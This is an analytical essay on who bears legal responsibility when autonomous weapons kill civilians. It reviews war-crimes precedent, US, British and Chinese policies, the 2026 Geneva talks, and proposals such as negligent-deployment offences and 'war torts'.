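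Finally, the prosecutor has to prove what the developer knew about how the army would use his product. After the Second World War, a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to concentration camps. The court sentenced him and his deputy to death because they had known that the camps were using the gas to kill people. It acquitted one of the firm's technicians. A conviction required both that knowledge and some influence over the supply.

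Developers of autonomous weapons will rarely know anything so specific. An engineer knows that some of his munitions will eventually hit civilians, but so does anyone who makes artillery shells. Suppose instead that a manager learns from a test that the munition nearly always strikes harvesters in dry fields. He deletes that page from the report to keep the contract, and he knows that the army will use the munition over wheat fields in August. He may then be the only person who is virtually certain that farmers will die. He doesn't want them to die, so he probably isn't an accomplice under the Rome Statute, which requires that an accomplice act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. But he might be guilty of committing the crime through the officers he deceived.

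Sparrow's comparison with parents fails in this case because the manager decided what to tell the army about the weapon and hid its worst fault. The comparison better fits an engineer who disclosed everything he knew. Officials who approve weapons may also bear some responsibility. Bo quotes Gaeta's suggestion that these officials could be criminally responsible for a serious failure to review new weapons, if the duty to do so binds them personally.

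### Whom do people actually blame?

Investigators, juries and victims' families sometimes blame people who had little control over what happened. Bo quotes research on aviation which found that pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and that the nearest human operators took the blame when supposedly foolproof technology failed. She sees the same tendency in some self-driving car cases, and worries that courts will treat the operators of autonomous weapons the same way.

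According to Bo, studies show that people are less tolerant of medical errors made by AI than of those made by humans. If the same is true of weapons, the public may reject a munition that is only slightly better than a soldier, even though it would pass Heller's test.

In Verdiesen's study at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, military and civilian staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. The study measured perceived agency, not blame. Most people think a guard dog has more agency than a rifle, but they still blame the owner who lets the dog loose in a playground. The finding would support Sparrow's fears only if people who see more agency in the weapon also blame the commander less.

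The way a researcher asks about blame can also determine the answer. If people must divide 100 points of blame among the commander, the manufacturer and the munition, every point they give the munition leaves one fewer for the humans. If they rate each separately, they can blame both the commander and the manufacturer fully. Separate ratings fit Schieman's view better, since he thinks a commander's blame is largely independent of anyone else's.

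Even a perfect survey couldn't show who deserves blame. Sparrow notes that destroying a guilty robot might satisfy a desire for revenge without being a punishment. It still wouldn't be a punishment if everybody felt better afterwards. But an army can use surveys to anticipate likely injustices. If nine out of ten officers would blame the sergeant for the burned harvester, even though he had never seen the test report that predicted it, the army should make sure its records show who had seen the report.

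## What rules apply now, and what changes are proposed?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the same international humanitarian law binds a commander whether he launches a loitering munition or sends a patrol. His country's criminal law and military discipline also apply. The Rome Statute usually applies only if he is a national of a member state or carries out the attack in one. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it.

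Some governments have also adopted their own policies, which work like standing orders. An army can discipline an officer who ignores one, but a victim's family generally can't sue the officer for it.

### The American directive

The best-known policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats told the UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" was meant to be flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission.

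The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The commander in the farmland example could exercise all his judgement before launch, by choosing the boundary, the two-hour limit and the threshold for a match. But the weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area he intended, or stop or get further instructions. A munition that crossed its boundary to reach a promising target would fail this requirement, even if the commander liked the result. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department has to test it again.

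Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". A later law requires the department to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review process.

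A waiver gives an officer in the field less reason to trust the developers and testers. He should ask whether his munition passed both reviews and, if it didn't, what testing the department skipped.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, unless the department has replaced it without publishing the new one. Under the memorandum, commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable" for protecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, a provision that does not cover foreign civilians.

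Officials describe the current rule in ways that are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports that Michael, the department's technology chief, has since insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level". A weapon that strikes unless the person monitoring it objects could satisfy both the directive and Michael's phrase, but it has no human in the loop.

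The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the phrase more precise. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon records how it selected its targets. Read literally, this would seem to rule out launching a munition with no radio link. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, so that a commander could learn that another brigade's munition had burned a harvester. Congress had not settled the final bill when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed it in October.

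Better rules would still depend on the people who apply them. In October the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. But if nobody monitors a munition after deployment, its commander may not learn of a fault until it has harmed civilians.

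### Britain and China

British forces follow a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, which cites JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. In its wider doctrine, the ministry promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Oversight" suggests that somebody watches the weapon while it operates, whereas an officer can finish exercising "judgment", the American term, before launch. The word "appropriate" may erase this difference, because the ministry that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Neither the British nor the American phrase specifies how many munitions one supervisor may handle.

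China proposed in 2022 that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves by itself. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the prohibition would affect almost no commanders. For example, it wouldn't cover the munition over the farmland if that munition had an abort button.

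### From the 2019 principles to the 2026 elements

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Two directly concern commanders. One requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The other requires them to ensure accountability under applicable international law, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

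Buchan and Tsagourias could cite the second principle, because it places autonomous weapons inside a system of command. But it describes the chain of command as human, which fits better with people operating a weapon than with a weapon being their subordinate. Under the first principle, a colonel can't blame the munition. That doesn't make the colonel guilty, because neither principle specifies who must answer for a strike or what that person must have known. The principles also aren't legally binding.

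The expert group spent the following years turning such general statements into something closer to rules. Its drafts in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had long preferred "judgment", while campaigners and many other governments wanted "control". An officer can exercise judgement and then lose all contact with the weapon, whereas control more naturally means that he can still affect what it does, although limits on where and for how long it operates are also a form of control. The wording seemed to require both judgement and control, but "context-appropriate" leaves room to argue that very little of either is needed in some settings, such as at sea.

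The more specific provisions, such as the limits on targets, area and duration in the December 2025 draft, would help a commander more. The June 2026 draft would require critical functions to be "adequately" traceable. That could matter a great deal after a strike, because armies would have to preserve the records that investigators need, but "adequately" is as vague as "appropriate".

The group's final report of September 2026 sets out "elements for an instrument", a phrase quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), but leaves open whether that instrument should be binding. This approach gives states a duty to regulate their own forces. It creates no new crime and doesn't alter the requirement in Article 28 of the Rome Statute that a subordinate commit a crime. The elements could still affect a trial indirectly. If an army adopted a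 rule against launching without a time limit and an officer ignored it, the prosecution would have good evidence that he took an unjustified risk.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Red Cross also wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

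The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this proposal. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes Russia as dragging out the talks to prevent tighter limits. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its war with Russia, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

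The talks ran overnight and ended early on 21 November. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", its president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will recommend its legal form in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. According to A News, the Red Cross urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly could also host negotiations itself,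 as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, suggested before the conference. A treaty made there wouldn't need the consent of the United States or Russia, but it wouldn't bind them unless they joined.

The rules for commanders won't change before 2028, and a binding protocol would take longer because each state has to accept it. If states adopted the prohibition the Red Cross wants, commanders might never receive unpredictable munitions, which could save more farmers than any prosecution. But the prohibition wouldn't settle who is responsible when a permitted munition causes a death. Several scholars have proposed ways to deal with that.

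### Continuing diligence

Three officers make it easier to compare the proposals. Each launches a munition at armoured vehicles, and each munition kills a farmer:

- An incurious officer never asked for the test results, which would have shown that the munition dives at harvesters.
- A reckless officer knew that the munition couldn't tell tractors from tanks. He launched it over nine tanks and one tractor, although he could easily have waited until the farmer went home.
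- A careful officer checked good tests and followed the manual.

The International Criminal Court would probably acquit all three of attacking civilians.

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, wants to extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons. In *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017), he proposes a duty of "dynamic diligence", under which a commander has to keep supervising the weapon instead of relying on its original approval. People have to remain able to step in, assess the weapon's performance regularly, and adjust the limits on matters such as time, distance and expected civilian harm.

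For the munition over the farmland, this might mean reading the strike records every evening, retesting after each software update, and shortening the time limit when vehicles start to move. The incurious officer would fail this standard, as would an officer who ran good tests at the start but never noticed that the harvest had begun. The duty especially suits weapons with trained models because their accuracy depends so much on their surroundings.

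Margulies makes the commander's duties clearer, but unless states rewrite Article 28, most prosecutions will fail for lack of a guilty subordinate before a judge considers how diligent the officer was. The duty would work better as a separate rule that an officer breaks by failing to supervise a weapon. A captain under fire can't audit software, so an army would also have to give him engineers who can, and hold more senior officers responsible if it didn't.

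### New crimes for taking risks

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems: New Frameworks for Individual Responsibility* (2016), Neha Jain (not the Jain who preferred to hold states responsible) looks for other ways to hold individuals responsible. She considers whether a person can commit a crime through a weapon much as he might through another human being, whether command responsibility could apply, and whether recklessness or negligence should be enough for liability. Accepting recklessness or negligence would change the most for a commander, because a court could judge him on the risk he created by using the weapon even if he never wanted to harm civilians.

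Treating the weapon as an instrument does little for the prosecution in the three cases, because it establishes the act but not the missing mental element. Liability for recklessness would cover the reckless officer, and liability for negligence would also cover the incurious one, but it would put him in the same legal category as people who massacre villagers. Jain's frameworks would also be hard to adopt at the International Criminal Court, because judges can't rewrite the Rome Statute and any amendment to its list of war crimes would bind only the member states that accepted it.

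Legislators could avoid the problem of labels by creating a separate crime of reckless or negligent deployment, with its own name and a lower penalty. The prosecution would have to prove that the accused released a weapon despite an unjustified risk to civilians, and knew or should have known of that risk. It would not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

German law already treats a commander's neglect as a separate offence from his soldiers' crimes. Under section 14 of its Code of Crimes against International Law, a commander who fails to supervise his subordinates properly is punishable if one of them commits an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented. The maximum sentence is five years if the failure was intentional and three if it was negligent. A deployment offence could take the same approach when a weapon, rather than a subordinate,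 causes the harm.

Such an offence could also be committed at the moment of launch, whatever the outcome, as with dangerous driving. The reckless officer would then be guilty even if his munition happened to hit a tank. That is fairer than making his guilt depend on where the tractor was, and investigators could act on a dangerous launch before anyone died.

A crime limited to recklessness would still give officers an incentive to stay ignorant, because one who left a bad test report unopened might escape liability. That is a good reason to punish negligence in some form.

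Crootof's comparison with careless artillery fire is the most serious difficulty for any deployment offence. The fair solution is to make the offence cover all weapons. But armies would resist this broader offence much more strongly, and judges would have to second-guess far more decisions made in combat.

A compromise would be to make recklessness a crime and leave negligence to military discipline. The United States could already discipline much of this negligence, because its military code punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect. An officer who didn't bother to read a weapon's test results could face that charge if he had clearly been given a duty to read them.

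### Sanctions without a trial

James Kraska, an American specialist in military law, thinks that those searching for a crime overlook how armed forces hold commanders to account. In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), he distinguishes criminal command responsibility from a wider command accountability, under which a commander answers to his superiors for everything his unit does, including with autonomous weapons. His superiors can reprimand him, remove him from command or end his career without proving that he or anyone else committed a crime.

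The US Navy used this power after two collisions in 2017. In June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had been in his cabin, but the Navy removed him from command. In August ten more sailors died when USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. Two days later the Navy also removed Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the fleet that included both ships but had been aboard neither. It said it had lost confidence in his ability to command.

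Nobody had to decide whether a ship could be Aucoin's subordinate. An army could treat a colonel the same way within days of his brigade's munitions burning two harvesters. It could also remove an officer who had done everything properly, since command is a position of trust rather than a right, but reprimanding him would be unfair.

Such sanctions depend on the armed forces being willing to judge themselves. Superiors may be lenient with a popular officer, or punish a junior one to protect the general who bought the munition. They can also use a reprimand to avoid trying an officer who deserves prison. The farmer's family usually has no part in the process and may never learn the outcome. Kraska's approach works best when the army publishes its findings and has to refer possible crimes to independent prosecutors.

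### Making the state pay

A state must make reparation for breaches of international law by its armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I expressly covers all acts by members of those forces. The state is responsible whether the breach came from one officer's reckless decision or from many small failures in a ministry, so there is no need to find one guilty person.

State responsibility still requires a breach. If the careful officer took all feasible precautions and honestly expected to hit a tank, the farmer's death may not have broken any rule, in which case the officer's country owes nothing. Even after a clear breach, payment may take many years. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, ruled in 2005 that Uganda had unlawfully used force in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it did not set the compensation, $325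 million, until 2022. A family that sues a foreign government in the courts of the family's own country will usually fail, because the same court held in 2012 that Germany was immune from lawsuits in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes.

Suing in the attacking state's courts is also difficult. In September 2009, six years before the attack on the Kunduz hospital, a German colonel in the same region ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors dropped the criminal case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were there, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim by victims' relatives. The government had voluntarily paid about a hundred families $5,000 each.

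Crootof's "war torts" proposal would give such families a claim to compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. A tort is a wrong usually remedied with money rather than punishment. In 2016 she proposed that states pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

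The wider version, which also covers soldiers' mistakes, is better. Under a rule for autonomous weapons alone, a widow whose husband was killed by such a weapon would receive money, but her neighbour, whose husband died because of a soldier's honest mistake, would not. The wider version would also cost much more, which makes governments less likely to accept it.

Liability without fault can make a state more careful, but only if the payments are large enough. Suppose a software correction costs $2 million and would prevent five deaths. If the state must pay $500,000 per death, the correction saves it a net $500,000. If it must pay $5,000 per death, the correction saves only $25,000 in payments, so a government that considered only money would not make it.

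This is also the proposal's greatest moral weakness. A rich country could treat compensation for civilian deaths as a running cost, and the officer who took the risk wouldn't pay any of it. War torts should therefore supplement prosecution, as Crootof intends, and compensating a victim shouldn't end the case against the reckless officer.

The table applies the proposals to the three officers, assuming that states had adopted each one and that courts or superiors enforced it.

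| Rule | Incurious officer | Reckless officer | Careful officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute today | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Margulies's diligence duty, without the need for a subordinate's crime | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Crime of reckless deployment | Not guilty, unless he suspected the fault | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Crime of negligent deployment | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
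| Kraska's command accountability | Reprimand or removal | Removal, and possibly a criminal referral | Possible removal, but no grounds for a reprimand |
| Ordinary state responsibility | State probably owes reparation | State owes reparation | State probably owes nothing |
| War torts | State pays | State pays | State pays, at least under the wider version |

A government can adopt most of these changes without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. It can create a deployment offence in national law, promise to pay the families of civilians its weapons kill, and order its army to publish the findings of its inquiries. International agreement matters most for the families of civilians killed by a state that won't do any of this voluntarily.
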